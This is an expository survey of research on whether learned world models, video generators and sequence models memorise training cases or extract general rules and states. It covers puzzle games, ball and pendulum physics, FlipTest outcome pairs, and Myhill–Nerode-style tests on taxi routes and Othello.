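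Because the models are programs, researchers can also see where a model combines rules with stored cases. In bp35, the screen shows fewer than 11 rows of a 28-row map and scrolls as the player moves. The agent's program stored 56 strips of the map, each with the frame in which the agent first saw it. When Skoutnev and colleagues deleted all the strips, the program still reproduced 353 of 407 distinct recorded transitions. For the other 54, it drew empty sky where the new part of the map should have been. As with the rooms in Doom, the rules do not determine the layout, so memorising it is the right solution. A test of rules should leave out such details or let the model observe them first.

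### Detecting memorisation in the training cases

In a deterministic game, a rule and a stored transition give the same answer for every training case. But when the outcome is random, no rule can predict which possibility occurred, so a network that predicts it on its training cases must have memorised them. *How Many Candidates Does a One-Step World Model Need?* (Song and Lee, 2026) uses this fact to define a memorisation index.

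In their main test, a ball hits a wall and leaves in one of four directions with equal probability. The background, colours, ball size and speed vary between episodes, so every training situation looks different and occurs with only one outcome. After training, the researchers draw 16 predictions for each of 200 training situations and calculate the share that match the direction the ball took. A network scores 0.25 if it has learned the true probabilities and 1 if it has memorised every outcome.

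A network trained by ordinary regression, which minimises squared error, scored 0.99 on the index. Song and Lee compared it with nearest-of-m training, in which the network generates m candidate futures and learns only from the one closest to the real outcome. ("Nearest" refers to the network's own candidates, not to stored training cases.) The index was 0.75 with m = 4 and 0.29 with m = 16.

More candidates reduce the reward for memorising. If a network picks directions at random, the chance that none of its candidates is right is

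(3/4)⁴ ≈ 0.32 for m = 4, and (3/4)¹⁶ ≈ 0.01 for m = 16.

With 16 candidates, one nearly always matches the real outcome, so memorising that outcome hardly lowers the training error. The distance between the outcomes also matters, because a miss adds less error when the nearest candidate is almost right. Song and Lee found that the expected size of a miss predicted memorisation better than the probability of a miss did.

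The network also needs some way to recognise each training situation. When every episode had the same colours, ball size and other visual details, the index for m = 4 fell from 0.75 to 0.26. The network had been retrieving each episode's outcome from its appearance, which has no effect on the bounce. This harmed its predictions in new situations, where the share of possible directions it predicted fell from 77 to 46 per cent as training went on and the index rose.

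The index provides evidence of memorisation without needing a separate baseline or a measure of similarity between images. But it applies only where outcomes are random and researchers can list them. A high score also doesn't show that the network has memorised everything. The regression network could still predict the ball's non-random movement to within about one pixel.

### Choosing the unseen cases

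An "unseen" case may be an untried action in a familiar state, a familiar action in a new place, or a new level. Scores can also mix seen and unseen cases. *Geometric Priors for Generalizable World Models via Vector Symbolic Architecture* (2026) describes models trained on 80 per cent of state-action pairs, and reports accuracy both on all transitions and on the 20 per cent held out. A table that stored the training data and failed everywhere else would score 80 per cent on all transitions.

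Another problem is that a model may have no way to work out the right answer. An untried key could do anything, so failing to predict its effect does not show that a model lacks the rules it could have learned. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) avoids this problem by testing only transitions that follow logically from the training data and a general rule. One of its worlds has 1,024 states with arbitrary labels. The action "left" moves between states according to a random shuffle, and "right" always reverses it. If "left" leads from state 7 to state 412 in the training data, then "right" must lead from 412 to 7.

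The researchers trained networks to predict the next state from the current state and action. The networks learned all the training transitions but did no better than chance on the held-out ones. Larger networks and longer training did not help. In worlds with several kinds of rule, 64 per cent of the wrong answers were the state that a different action would have produced from the same starting state. This is case-based generalisation, in which the network copies a stored case with the same starting state but the wrong action.

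Whether a network memorises or generalises can depend on how it is trained, even when its architecture and data stay the same. The researchers changed the training by giving the network a starting state and two actions but hiding the state in between, so that it had to combine the actions internally. Average accuracy on held-out transitions rose to 96 per cent for three kinds of rule: actions that reverse each other, actions whose order does not matter, and actions that equal two others in succession. Accuracy stayed at chance for a fourth kind, in which repeating an action several times leads back to the start.

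The difficulty of an unseen case also depends on how many steps of inference it takes. In a world where the order of two actions does not matter, a network trained on pairs of actions correctly predicted 95 per cent of the transitions that followed directly from the training data. Accuracy was 49 per cent when the network had to infer another unseen transition first, 15 per cent with three rounds of inference and 5 per cent with four. A test containing only transitions that followed directly from the training data would have made the network look as if it had fully learned the rule.

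### Choosing the distance and the baseline

With arbitrary labels, states 7 and 8 have nothing in common, so a network cannot use similarity to make predictions, as it can with pictures. Detkov and Thomson repeated their experiment in simulated rooms, where an agent moves forwards, backwards and sideways. Networks trained to predict the next picture were right in 50 per cent of unseen cases for actions that reverse each other, and 51 per cent for actions whose order does not matter. A baseline that only shifted the pixels of the current picture scored 41 and 44 per cent, and the networks fell to chance when the researchers replaced the pictures with state labels, so much of their apparent success had come from visual similarity. The version with hidden intermediate pictures scored 83 and 93 per cent, which pixel shifting cannot explain.

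The lookup table in Onoda and colleagues' study is weaker than it could be. Its small blocks miss anything that arrives from outside them, such as the player's token in the game ka59, which moves three cells at a time. Larger blocks are less likely to match exactly, and using 5 by 5 blocks raised the table's overall score only from 32.9 to 34.5 per cent. WARC's lead therefore rules out these tables as an explanation of its performance, but not every kind of retrieval.

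A better distance would ignore details that do not affect the outcome. *How To Train Your World Model* (2026) describes a stronger retriever for environments with text observations. It converts each stored observation and action into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and finds the five stored transitions most similar to the new case. A language model then uses these examples to predict what happens next. Beating this system would be a stronger result than beating a table of small blocks. But if the system did well, that would not show that lookup is enough, because the language model might infer a rule from the five examples instead of copying one.

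## Predicting physical motion outside the training examples

In a puzzle game, objects occupy whole cells, so researchers can check whether the training data included an exact test case. Physical motion is continuous, so a ball in a test will almost never match a training ball exactly. Its speed may be close to speeds in the training data, in a gap between them, or outside their range. A network that has learned that a ball keeps its velocity when no force acts on it should handle all three cases, while one that relies on similar examples should get worse as the nearest example gets further away.

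Most of the evidence comes from video generators, which continue a scene from one or more starting frames. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) describe a debate about these generators much like the one about game simulators and language models, with sceptics adding that a network that learns only by watching can hardly tell causes from correlations. They filmed 66 physical events, such as a rubber duck interrupting a row of falling dominoes, and had eight generators continue them. On a scale where two recordings of the same event score 100 per cent, the best generator scored 29.5 per cent, and the scores were unrelated to how realistic the videos looked. However, the contents of the generators' training data are largely unknown, so it is hard to say how much these events differed from the training examples.

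### Balls outside the training range

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, avoided this problem by training video diffusion networks from scratch on a simple two-dimensional simulator. Each video shows a ball rolling at constant velocity, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball with some sideways speed falling under gravity. The network receives the first three frames, which are enough to work out the velocity, and generates the rest of a 32-frame video. A program then locates the coloured pixels, calculates each ball's velocity and compares it with the simulator's.

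The training balls had speeds from 1 to 4 and radii from 0.7 to 1.5, in the simulator's units. The out-of-distribution balls were slower (0 to 0.8), faster (4.5 to 6), smaller or larger. For constant motion, a network with 310 million parameters and 3 million training videos had an average velocity error of 0.012 within the training range, close to the measuring program's error of 0.010 on the simulator's own videos. Outside the range, the network's error was 0.427. More data did not reliably help. As the training set grew from 30,000 to 300,000 and then 3 million videos, a smaller network's error outside the range went from 0.433 to 0.328 and back up to 0.358.

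These averages alone do not show that the network copies training examples. If it replaced every unfamiliar speed with the nearest training speed, and the test speeds were evenly spread, its average error would be 0.6 for slow balls and 1.25 for fast ones. But the 0.427 figure also includes balls with a familiar speed and an unfamiliar size, so it is hard to compare with these values.

Experiments with gaps in the training data are more informative. Kang and colleagues trained a network only on balls moving at speeds from 1 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4. When the starting frames showed a speed in between, the predicted ball tended to speed up or slow down towards one of those ranges, which violates the law of inertia. When the researchers narrowed the gap, or moved some training examples into the middle of it, the network predicted most of the missing speeds correctly. A network that had learned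 to keep a ball's speed constant would not have needed either change.

In another experiment, the training balls moved at speeds of 2.5 to 4 and the test balls at 1 to 2.5. When all the training balls moved right, the network made the slow balls move too fast. When the researchers added mirrored copies of the training videos, so that balls moved both ways, a slow ball moving right would occasionally reverse just after the starting frames. Kang and colleagues suggest that a mirrored video was the network's closest match. But in velocity, a ball moving right at 1 is closer to the slowest training ball moving right (a difference of 1.5) than to the slowest one moving left (3.5). If copying explains the reversals, the network must be using a measure of closeness other than velocity, one that gives little weight to the direction of slow movement.

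The network did better at collisions whose starting velocities fell in a hole in the training data. Each collision has two starting velocities, so it can be plotted as a point on a plane. Kang and colleagues removed squares from this plane and tested the network on the missing points. Errors were small inside the convex hull of the training data, which is the area that a rubber band stretched around the training points would enclose, and large outside it. The network seems to have fitted a smooth curve through its examples. If it had learned a law of collisions, it would have worked outside the hull too, and if it had returned the nearest stored collision unchanged, it would have been wrong inside the hole.

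### Which example does the network copy?

Kang and colleagues also tested which features their networks use to match new videos to training examples. They trained a network on red balls and blue squares, then gave it the starting frames of videos showing a blue ball or a red square. Immediately after those frames, the blue ball turned into a square and the red square turned into a ball. This happened in all 1,400 test cases, so the network matched examples by colour rather than shape.

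Similar tests of other pairs of attributes showed that the network was most likely to preserve colour, followed by size, velocity and then shape. For example, after training on fast blue balls and slow red ones, the network kept a slow blue ball blue but made it much faster. This change in speed disappeared when all the balls were red, so that colour could not conflict with speed.

The order may reflect how many pixels each attribute affects. Changing a ball's colour alters nearly every pixel in it, while turning it into a square alters only the corners. Kang and colleagues tested this with a ball and a ring, which differ in many more pixels than a ball and a square. The network no longer always preserved colour over shape. It sometimes turned a red ring into a red ball and sometimes into a blue ring. This supports the idea that the network compares cases roughly by how much of the picture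 differs. That is a poor way to predict motion, because an object's colour doesn't affect how it moves.

Video generators can also fail without copying. Suppose someone requests a physical value θ, such as a strength of gravity, beyond the largest familiar value θ_edge. A network that copies the nearest case should produce θ_edge. A network that falls back on a default θ₀, such as the Earth's gravity, should produce a mixture,

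αθ + (1 − α)θ₀, with α between 0 and 1.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PhysWeep*, tested both ideas on three publicly available generators by tracking an object in each video and calculating the value its path implied. Neither idea fitted the results. In CogVideoX's videos of a thrown ball, the strength of gravity depended on the random seed, which sets the starting noise, and hardly at all on the gravity requested. A test that averaged over seeds would miss this, because each video follows a consistent but wrong law. The researchers requested gravity by text, for instance by placing the scene on the Moon or Jupiter, so the generator may have failed to connect the words with the motion, which is different from not knowing how things fall.

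### New combinations of familiar objects

Kang and colleagues also found evidence of more flexible learning. They used a simulator in which a red ball and four other objects fall and collide. The four objects are of different types, chosen from eight, which gives 70 possible combinations. The researchers held out 10 of these and trained networks on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, with 100,000 videos of each combination. Ten people then judged whether the networks' videos of the held-out combinations obeyed the laws of physics. They rejected 67 per cent of the videos from networks trained on 6 combinations, 18 per cent with 30 and 10 per cent with 60. For new videos of combinations used in training, they rejected only 2 or 3 per cent.

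The network therefore does not need to have seen the exact set of objects before. But the held-out combinations were not very different from the 60 used in training. Each shares three of its four types with 16 other combinations, at least 7 of which were in the training set. The test was harder with only 6 training combinations. Every pair of types appeared together somewhere in the training data, yet two thirds of the videos of new groups of four were implausible. The researchers attribute the improvement from 6 to 60 combinations to variety, although the number of videos also rose tenfold. People judging the videos by intuition may also accept a collision that looks fine but has the wrong speeds.

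Smaller experiments show what the network can combine. In one, half of the training videos showed a square moving while a ball stayed still, and the other half showed the ball bouncing off a wall while the square stayed still. The network correctly predicted a scene in which both moved. In another experiment, it combined collisions from one set of videos with bounces off a wall from another. However, when none of the bouncing videos contained the red ball, that ball sometimes vanished after a collision. Kang and colleagues suggest that the ball disappeared because the network retrieved a bouncing video that didn't contain it. A network that joins pieces of training videos, like the image generators that assemble mosaics of training patches, could produce both the successes and this failure.

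### Building part of the law into the network

The videos do contain enough information to predict unfamiliar speeds. Li, Liu and colleagues showed this in *Learning How the World Evolves* (2026), using Kang and colleagues' simulator and a network with some mechanics built in. The network reduces each of three starting frames to a set of coordinates. It subtracts successive coordinates to get velocities, and successive velocities to get an acceleration. The trained part predicts only how the acceleration changes. A fixed formula then updates the acceleration, velocity and position in turn, and the network draws the next frame by shifting the pixels of the last starting frame.

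The table gives the average position error across five kinds of motion for the full system, two versions that each lack one feature, and a standard video diffusion network.

| Network | Error within training range | Error outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard video diffusion | 0.069 | 0.369 |
| Without the built-in update formula | 0.104 | 0.273 |
| Without coordinates | 0.062 | 0.151 |
| Full system | 0.044 | 0.057 |

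After training only on red balls moving from left to right, the full system correctly predicted a blue square moving from right to left. Much of this success comes from the design. For a ball at constant velocity, the trained part only has to learn that the acceleration does not change, and the formula then works at any speed. The system also draws future frames by shifting existing pixels, which makes it hard for a blue square to turn into a red ball. The result shows that reading position and velocity in a reusable form, and updating them by a general rule, is enough to fix the failure that Kang and colleagues found. Because the designers supplied much of the law, it does not show that a network can discover the law from video.

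### A lamp in an earthquake

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, found that standard video generators can learn a physical law without a physics formula in their training objective. They took six generators already trained on large video collections and trained small additions to them on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a shaking ceiling. They used the generators' usual training objective, which compares generated videos with the training videos. Before this training, none of the six could produce a normal swing.

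The generator receives the first frame and the movement of the ceiling, recorded 120 times a second, and produces 12 seconds of video in windows of 2 seconds. Each window after the first also takes the last 2 seconds of the generator's own output as input. The lamp and its rod form a pendulum with a moving support. If θ is the angle of the rod and u the horizontal position of the support, the motion follows

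θ″ + 2ζω θ′ + ω² sin θ = −(u″ / L) cos θ, with ω² = g / L.

One prime marks a rate of change and two mark an acceleration. L is the equivalent length, which depends on how the lamp's mass is distributed and sets its natural period. The damping ratio ζ is 0.005, so a swing dies away slowly.

In 400 new cases, the most accurate generator, Wan2.2, misplaced the lamp horizontally by an average of 18.7 millimetres, less than one pixel. Most of the motion is a small, simple swing, so a low error does not show which parts of the equation a generator has learned. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore tested three tiers of behaviour, each requiring a more complete version of the mechanics than the last.

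- **Resonance.** For small angles, sin θ is almost equal to θ. The lamp then follows slow movements of the ceiling, swings most when the shaking is close to its natural frequency, and barely responds to fast shaking. All six generators reproduced this.
- **The arc.** A rigid rod keeps the lamp on a circle, so the lamp has to rise as it swings. A point at distance D from the support that has moved sideways by x rises by D − √(D² − x²), or about x²/2D. For a rod of 1 metre and a swing of 20 centimetres, the rise is 2 centimetres, about one pixel. Five generators stayed closer to the circle than to a path that never rises.
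- **Softening.** Because sin θ is smaller than θ, gravity pulls a wide swing back less strongly than the small-angle equation predicts, and the swing takes longer. If T₀ is the period of a very small swing, the period of a swing that starts at angle θ₀, measured in radians, is about T₀(1 + θ₀²/16). It grows by 7.1 per cent between 10 and 60 degrees. Five generators reproduced this lengthening when they received 2 seconds of a correct swing first.

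Softening contributed only 0.74 per cent of the swing's squared displacement in training, mostly in the 1 per cent of windows in which the lamp swung beyond 45 degrees. To check that the generators were not copying the period from the 2 seconds of input, the researchers replaced those seconds with a swing that ended in the same position but whose period did not depend on its size. Most of the softening remained. Because training included some wide swings, though few, this tier tests whether a generator can learn from a weak signal, not whether it can go beyond its data.

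### Changing the earthquake halfway

A generator might also do well by matching a new earthquake to a similar one in its training data and replaying the lamp's motion from that one. To test this, Li, Wang and colleagues made 63 altered versions of 24 new cases by halving, switching or stopping the shaking after 6 seconds. The training records contained no changes like these. Until the change, the generator had the same history as in the original, so any difference afterwards had to come from the new shaking.

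The researchers scored the difference between the two versions, not the motion itself. If Δx is the true change in the lamp's position and Δx̂ the change in the generated video, the score is

N = RMS(Δx̂ − Δx) / RMS(Δx),

where RMS is the root mean square over time. A perfect response scores 0. A lamp that moved rigidly with the ceiling would score 1, and a generator that ignored the change would score above 0.74 in every version. Wan2.2 scored below 0.5, with a change in the right direction, in 60 of the 63 versions. Four other generators managed this in 53 to 63, and the sixth, SANA-Video, in 27. Replaying whole training videos cannot explain these results, although a network that combined shorter responses to shaking might still do well.

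### Lengths outside the training range

Testing lamps of unfamiliar length is the closest parallel to Kang and colleagues' tests at unfamiliar speeds. The training lamps had equivalent lengths from 0.81 to 1.51 metres, and the researchers also tested lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres. For each generated swing, they found the value of L that matched it best, which they called the fitted length. If the generator copied the nearest training case, the fitted length would be about 0.81 metres for the shorter lamp and 1.51 metres for the longer one.

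The fitted length was outside the training range, on the correct side, in every case for Wan2.2 and two other generators, and in at least 33 of 36 cases for a fourth. Wan2.2's median error was at most 6.3 per cent, whereas the nearest training lengths were 14 to 17 per cent away. This is good evidence against case-based generalisation in this setting, but the tests went only a little beyond the training data. The period grows with the square root of the length, so a 1.76-metre lamp takes about 2.66 seconds per swing and a 1.51-metre lamp about 2.47. By comparison, the fastest of Kang and colleagues' test balls moved 50 per cent faster than any ball in training.

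The generators inferred the length from the picture. They also received it as a number, but when the researchers gave every lamp the same wrong number, the fitted lengths still followed the true ones. In scenes with two or three hanging objects, the better generators made each object swing at its own period, although every training video showed a single lamp. Wan2.2 could also make a lamp in a real photograph swing with about the right timing.

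Much of this ability seems to come from the generators' earlier training. Li, Wang and colleagues trained two other networks on the lamp videos without that earlier training. On ordinary new cases, these networks had about half the error of Wan2.2, and both reproduced the softening after 2 seconds of input. But their fitted lengths went beyond the training range in only 14 to 18 of 36 cases. When a scene contained three objects, the networks merged them into one in the centre, where the lamp had been in every training video. When they started from a single frame of a lamp at 45 or 60 degrees, the object lost its shape.

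A closer fit to familiar cases can therefore come with worse predictions on unfamiliar ones. The comparison also leaves unclear which cases are new to the generator. Large video collections may well include swings, pendulums and several objects hanging side by side, so a length outside the range of the lamp videos may still be within the range of the generator's full training data. Kang and colleagues, by contrast, knew that their networks' training data contained no faster balls.

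### When a few centimetres decide the outcome

Both studies measure small differences in motion. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses situations in which a small difference reverses the outcome. For example, a box stays on a desk if its centre is 2.9 centimetres inside the edge and falls if its centre is 2.9 centimetres beyond it, but the two pictures look almost the same. The paper's test, FlipTest, contains 300 such pairs, half of them simulated and half realistic scenes, including balls that may or may not fit through a pipe and seesaws that may tip either way. Each generator receives one frame and a prompt that mentions both possible outcomes. Two vision-language models, which answer questions about images and video, then classify which outcome the generated video shows.

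A generator solves a pair only if it shows the right outcome for both frames. One that makes the box fall every time is right about half of the frames but solves no pairs, because one box in each pair should stay. One that chose at random would solve ½ × ½, or 25 per cent. More generally, if a generator ignores the difference between the frames and makes the box fall with probability p each time, it solves a share of

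p(1 − p)

of the pairs. This is never more than 25 per cent, and it drops to 9 per cent if p is 0.9. A score below 25 per cent is therefore what we should expect from a generator with a habitual outcome.

The best of 11 generators, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 18.3 per cent of the pairs, including 31.3 per cent of the realistic ones and 5.3 per cent of the simulated ones. Among pairs where both outcomes were clear, the 11 generators showed the same outcome for both frames in 72 per cent of realistic pairs and 89 per cent of simulated ones. The strict scoring, which counts an unclear video or a disagreement between the two judges as a failure, does not explain the low scores. Gemini Omni's videos were clear for 112 of the 150 simulated pairs, but it solved only 8.

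The generators rarely changed the outcome within a pair. If these changes were random, a generator would reverse the two outcomes as often as it got them right. In the simulated scenes, the 11 generators together got 60 pairs right and reversed 42, which is not far from chance. In the realistic scenes, they got 307 right and reversed 55, so they do use some information in those pictures. Luo and colleagues suggest that they use familiar visual cues, such as a cup that visibly hangs over a table edge, rather than a precise estimate of position.

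### Controls and sweeps

A generator could solve some pairs by reacting to every small change in the picture. To detect this, Luo and colleagues made four evenly spaced versions of a simulated scene, at −3δ, −δ, +δ and +3δ from the boundary. The outcome should change only between −δ and +δ. All 11 generators changed their outcome about as often at the other steps as at the boundary. The difference between the two rates ranged from −7 to +7 percentage points, and none was clearly different from zero. A vision-language model that answered in words from the same frames changed its answer at 61 per cent of boundary steps and 15 per cent of the others.

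A generator might still respond to larger differences, or put the boundary in the wrong place. To test this, the researchers moved an object across the boundary in 30 small steps, in 16 simulated scenes. For the three video generators they tested this way, the chance of each outcome hardly changed across the steps. The predictions of two vision-language models did change, but the models began to predict the event too early.

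The frames contain the information that the generators fail to use. A coding agent that wrote programs to measure the picture predicted more than 99 per cent of the frames in these sweeps correctly and solved 93.3 per cent of the realistic pairs. Another version also built each scene in a physics simulator, but running the simulation changed its prediction in only 4 of 761 cases, so predicting the motion was easy once the agent had measured the scene.

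When Luo and colleagues then stated the correct outcome in the prompt, Gemini Omni got 73.7 per cent of the pairs right, up from 18.3 per cent, so it can usually draw the right event but usually cannot choose it from the frame alone. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AxE*, found a related gap in twenty generators that had to continue scenes of people and robots handling objects. The generators often timed events correctly, but even for the best one, only about a quarter of the well-timed events had the right content.

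### Law, state and propagation

To predict motion, a network has to estimate the state from its input, apply a law to that state, and use the result in the next prediction. Experiments by Li, Wang and colleagues show that each of these steps can fail while the others work.

A failure to estimate the state is the easiest to see. When the video generator HunyuanVideo-1.5 received a single frame of a lamp at rest at 60 degrees, the lamp hung motionless in the air. When it instead received 2 seconds of a true swing ending in the same position, the lamp swung, and its period was longer for wider swings, as it should be. So the generator could follow the law but could not set up the right starting state from one unfamiliar picture. Only Wan2.2 could set up that state reliably enough to reproduce the longer period for wider swings, in three out of four sets of random seeds.

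Propagation fails when a generator passes on a slightly wrong state. Each window takes its starting position and velocity from the previous window's frames. When the researchers replaced those frames with correct ones, the horizontal error 2 seconds later fell by 61 to 76 per cent. The lamp's weak damping removes only 2 to 4 per cent of an old error per window, so errors from successive windows add up almost in full, and L in the earlier error bound is just below 1.

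A version of Wan2.2 failed to reproduce the law itself in a different system, a block that rocks on a shaking floor and loses speed each time it hits the ground. The model reproduced the rocking, but the loss of speed at each impact was at most 31 per cent of the true value, and giving the model correct frames did not raise it to half the true value. The researchers suggest that the network may have done better on swinging because swinging gives it evidence about the law in every frame, whereas an impact is over almost at once.

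*Apple-π* (2026) tries to test similar abilities separately by having generators copy physical quantities from a picture, choose the right formula and then generate the motion. A version of Wan2.2 tuned for reasoning scored 0.923 out of 1 for copying the numbers, 0.001 for the formula and 0.201 for the motion. But the formula test requires the generator to write an equation inside a video. Li, Wang and colleagues' generators reproduced pendulum motion without writing equations, so failing this test is weak evidence about whether a generator's motion obeys a law.

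### Can the three studies be reconciled?

The lamp study and FlipTest share three generators, Wan2.2, HunyuanVideo-1.5 and Cosmos3-Nano. After training on lamps, Wan2.2 could judge an unfamiliar length from a picture to within a few per cent, but it solved only 14 per cent of FlipTest's pairs. Much of the disagreement between the studies must therefore come from their different tasks and how they prepared the generators.

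| | Kang and colleagues | Li, Wang and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier training | None in the main tests | Large video collections | Large video collections |
| Training on similar scenes | 30,000 to 3 million videos | 5,206 videos | None |
| Input | Three frames | One frame and the ceiling's movement, then the generator's own output | One frame and a text prompt |
| Scene | Coloured shapes | Hanging objects, mostly on black | 25 kinds of everyday or simulated event |
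| Measure | Velocity error | Position error and three tests of the equation | Which of the possible outcomes occurs |

FlipTest's generators had no chance to learn which detail of a scene mattered. Luo and colleagues conclude that current methods of training networks to predict frames do not make them extract precise physical states. The lamp study is evidence against a general version of this claim, because its generators learned to read a lamp's length with their ordinary training objective. But its scenes were very uniform, and it is still unknown whether a few thousand videos of boxes on desks would teach a generator to find the edge that determines the outcome.

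FlipTest also does not fully separate reading the state from having learned the law. A prompt that gives away the outcome makes both unnecessary. A prompt that gave only the position of the box's centre would be a better test, because the generator would still have to apply the law. The vision-language models' success shows that the position is visible in the frame. The generators may also represent the position internally but fail to use it, and no test of their output can rule this out.

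Kang and colleagues' results similarly don't show why a ball at speed 6 would slow down after the starting frames. The network may have estimated its speed as closer to those seen in training, or it may have estimated the speed correctly and then applied a rule that holds only for speeds seen in training. Accumulated error is a less likely cause, because the network generates the whole video together instead of using each generated frame to produce the next.

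Earlier training does not guarantee success either. Kang and colleagues further trained an existing generator, Stable Video Diffusion, on balls moving at constant velocity. Its error was 0.051 within the training range and 0.908 outside it, both higher than the errors of a network they trained from scratch. Li, Wang and colleagues used newer generators and trained small additions while keeping the original weights fixed, which may have preserved more of what the generators had already learned. No study has applied both methods to the same generator and the same motion.

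None of the three studies compared its networks with a retrieval baseline like the lookup table for puzzle games, so case-based generalisation remains an interpretation of the errors. It fits the balls that change speed or shape to match a training group, but not the lamps whose periods go beyond the nearest training length. In FlipTest, a model that repeats one outcome could be copying a typical video or following a strong default, and the test does not distinguish between the two.

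## Testing whether different histories lead to the same state

A network trained on lists of moves or directions never draws its environment. It outputs only the next item in a sequence, so there is no ball or lamp to measure. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about formal languages, offers another way to find out whether such a network keeps track of the state. Let C(h) be the set of all legal continuations of a history h. Two histories h₁ and h₂ lead to the same state exactly when

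C(h₁) = C(h₂).

A state here contains only what affects which later moves are legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents tests based on this idea for environments with finitely many states and fixed rules. The tests require only the true rules and the model's outputs.

### Two move orders, one board

In a simple game, players take turns dropping discs into two columns, A and B, each with room for three discs, until the board is full. The histories AB and BA both leave one disc in each column. The colours are swapped, but colour doesn't affect which moves are legal, so both histories lead to the same state, (1, 1). After either history, players can add two more discs to each column in any order.

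The history AA leads to a different state, (2, 0), with room for one more disc in column A and three in column B. Both columns are still open, so the legal next moves are the same as in (1, 1). The difference appears only later. The shortest continuations that are legal from (1, 1) but not from (2, 0) are

AA, ABA, BAA, ABBA, BABA and BBAA.

Vafa and colleagues call such a set the boundary between two states. In their tests, a model accepts a continuation if it gives every move a probability above 1 per cent.

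The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state, such as AB and BA. A model passes if it accepts the same continuations after both. The researchers sample 30 continuations that the model accepts after one history, and the pair scores zero if the model rejects any of them after the other. The distinction test uses histories that lead to different states, such as AB and AA. The true boundary between them consists of continuations that are valid after AB but not after AA. Recall is the share of these that the model accepts after AB and rejects after AA. Precision is the share of the model's own boundary that is correct.

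A model that always gives each column a 50 per cent chance passes the compression test because it treats all histories alike, but its recall is zero. A model that uses a local rule, closing a column only after three consecutive discs there, fails the compression test. After BA it correctly rejects AAA, but after AB it accepts AAA because the disc in column B has interrupted the run.

Both models would still choose a legal next move most of the time. Vafa and colleagues show how misleading this can be, using a version of the game with seven columns of 1,000 cells each. A model that gives every column the same probability, regardless of the board, picks a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states. Perfect next-move prediction after every possible history would prove that a model had recovered the rules, but nearly perfect prediction is only weak evidence, because states that differ in important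 ways often allow the same next move.

Passing both tests would still not show conceptual structure, since a table of the small game's 16 states and their legal moves would pass.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues' main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each training sequence listed an origin and a destination, then directions such as "north" or "east". One model learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths on maps with slightly altered street lengths ("noisy" paths), and a third from random walks through the streets.

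The models gave excellent directions. For new pairs of origin and destination, the shortest-path model found the true shortest path 97 per cent of the time. The researchers then introduced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a valid route to the destination. All figures in the table are percentages.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
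|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn legal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Current location read by a probe | 91 | 92 | 99 |
| Compression | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Distinction, precision | 35 | 37 | 99 |
| Distinction, recall | 20 | 24 | 100 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| Valid routes, detours at 1% of turns | 69 | 52 | 99 |
| Valid routes, detours at 10% of turns | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| Valid routes, detours at 50% of turns | 0 | 0 | 97 |
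| Valid routes, detours at 75% of turns | 0 | 0 | 74 |

A single detour was apparently often enough to make the shortest-path model fail on a route. The model failed on 31 per cent of routes when detours occurred at 1 per cent of turns. Sequences in its training set average about 41 items, so at that rate roughly a third of routes should contain at least one detour.

The random-walk model did far better with detours, probably because its training included many inefficient routes. It also had about 40 times as much data as the shortest-path model. But the amount of data alone does not explain the difference, since the noisy-path model had 14 times as much as the shortest-path model and did slightly worse with detours. Even the random-walk model failed the compression test for half the states, although it scored 100 per cent when the comparison covered only the single next turn after each of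 the two histories.

The researchers also tried to draw the street map implied by each model's routes. They kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever a route allowed it. If a model took a turn that didn't exist, their algorithm invented the street that let the route continue furthest. The random-walk model's map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's own. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's errors were more than occasional slips on an otherwise correct map. The model may have had no single map, because its compression failures show that the turns it accepted at an intersection depended on how it had got there.

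Sequence models can do well on these tests, as one trained on random legal Othello games did. It scored 98 per cent on compression and 100 per cent on recall, and 97 per cent of its games stayed legal when detours replaced a tenth of its moves. A model trained on championship games scored 0 per cent on compression and 27 per cent on recall, and only 5 per cent of its games stayed legal under the same detours. Skilled players avoid most positions, so their games provide little evidence about which moves are legal in those positions.

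### What a network extrapolates by

A network that passes or fails such tests on its training task could behave differently on a new one. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the inductive bias probe to examine this. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer certain ways of generalising from limited data. In the two-column game, for example, we could label every board 0 or 1 at random and train a copy of the network on a few labelled histories. If the network groups histories by the board they produce, a copy that has learned the label for AB should give BA the same label.

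For Othello, the researchers created 100 such tasks with 100 labelled examples each, trained a separate copy of the network on each task, and compared the copies' predictions for other histories. One score measures how often histories that lead to the same board receive the same prediction, and the other measures how often histories that lead to different boards receive different predictions. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. "Untrained" networks learned the tasks without first learning to predict Othello moves.

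| Network | Same board, untrained | Same board, trained | Different boards, untrained | Different boards, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

After training on Othello, the move each of the five networks rated most likely was legal more than 99 per cent of the time. But the training did not make the transformer more likely to treat two routes to the same board alike. The other four networks improved on this measure, but all five became worse at distinguishing different boards. That decline is hard to interpret on its own, because a network whose predictions vary haphazardly will also give different boards different labels. The trained networks' low scores on both measures are more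 informative than the decline.

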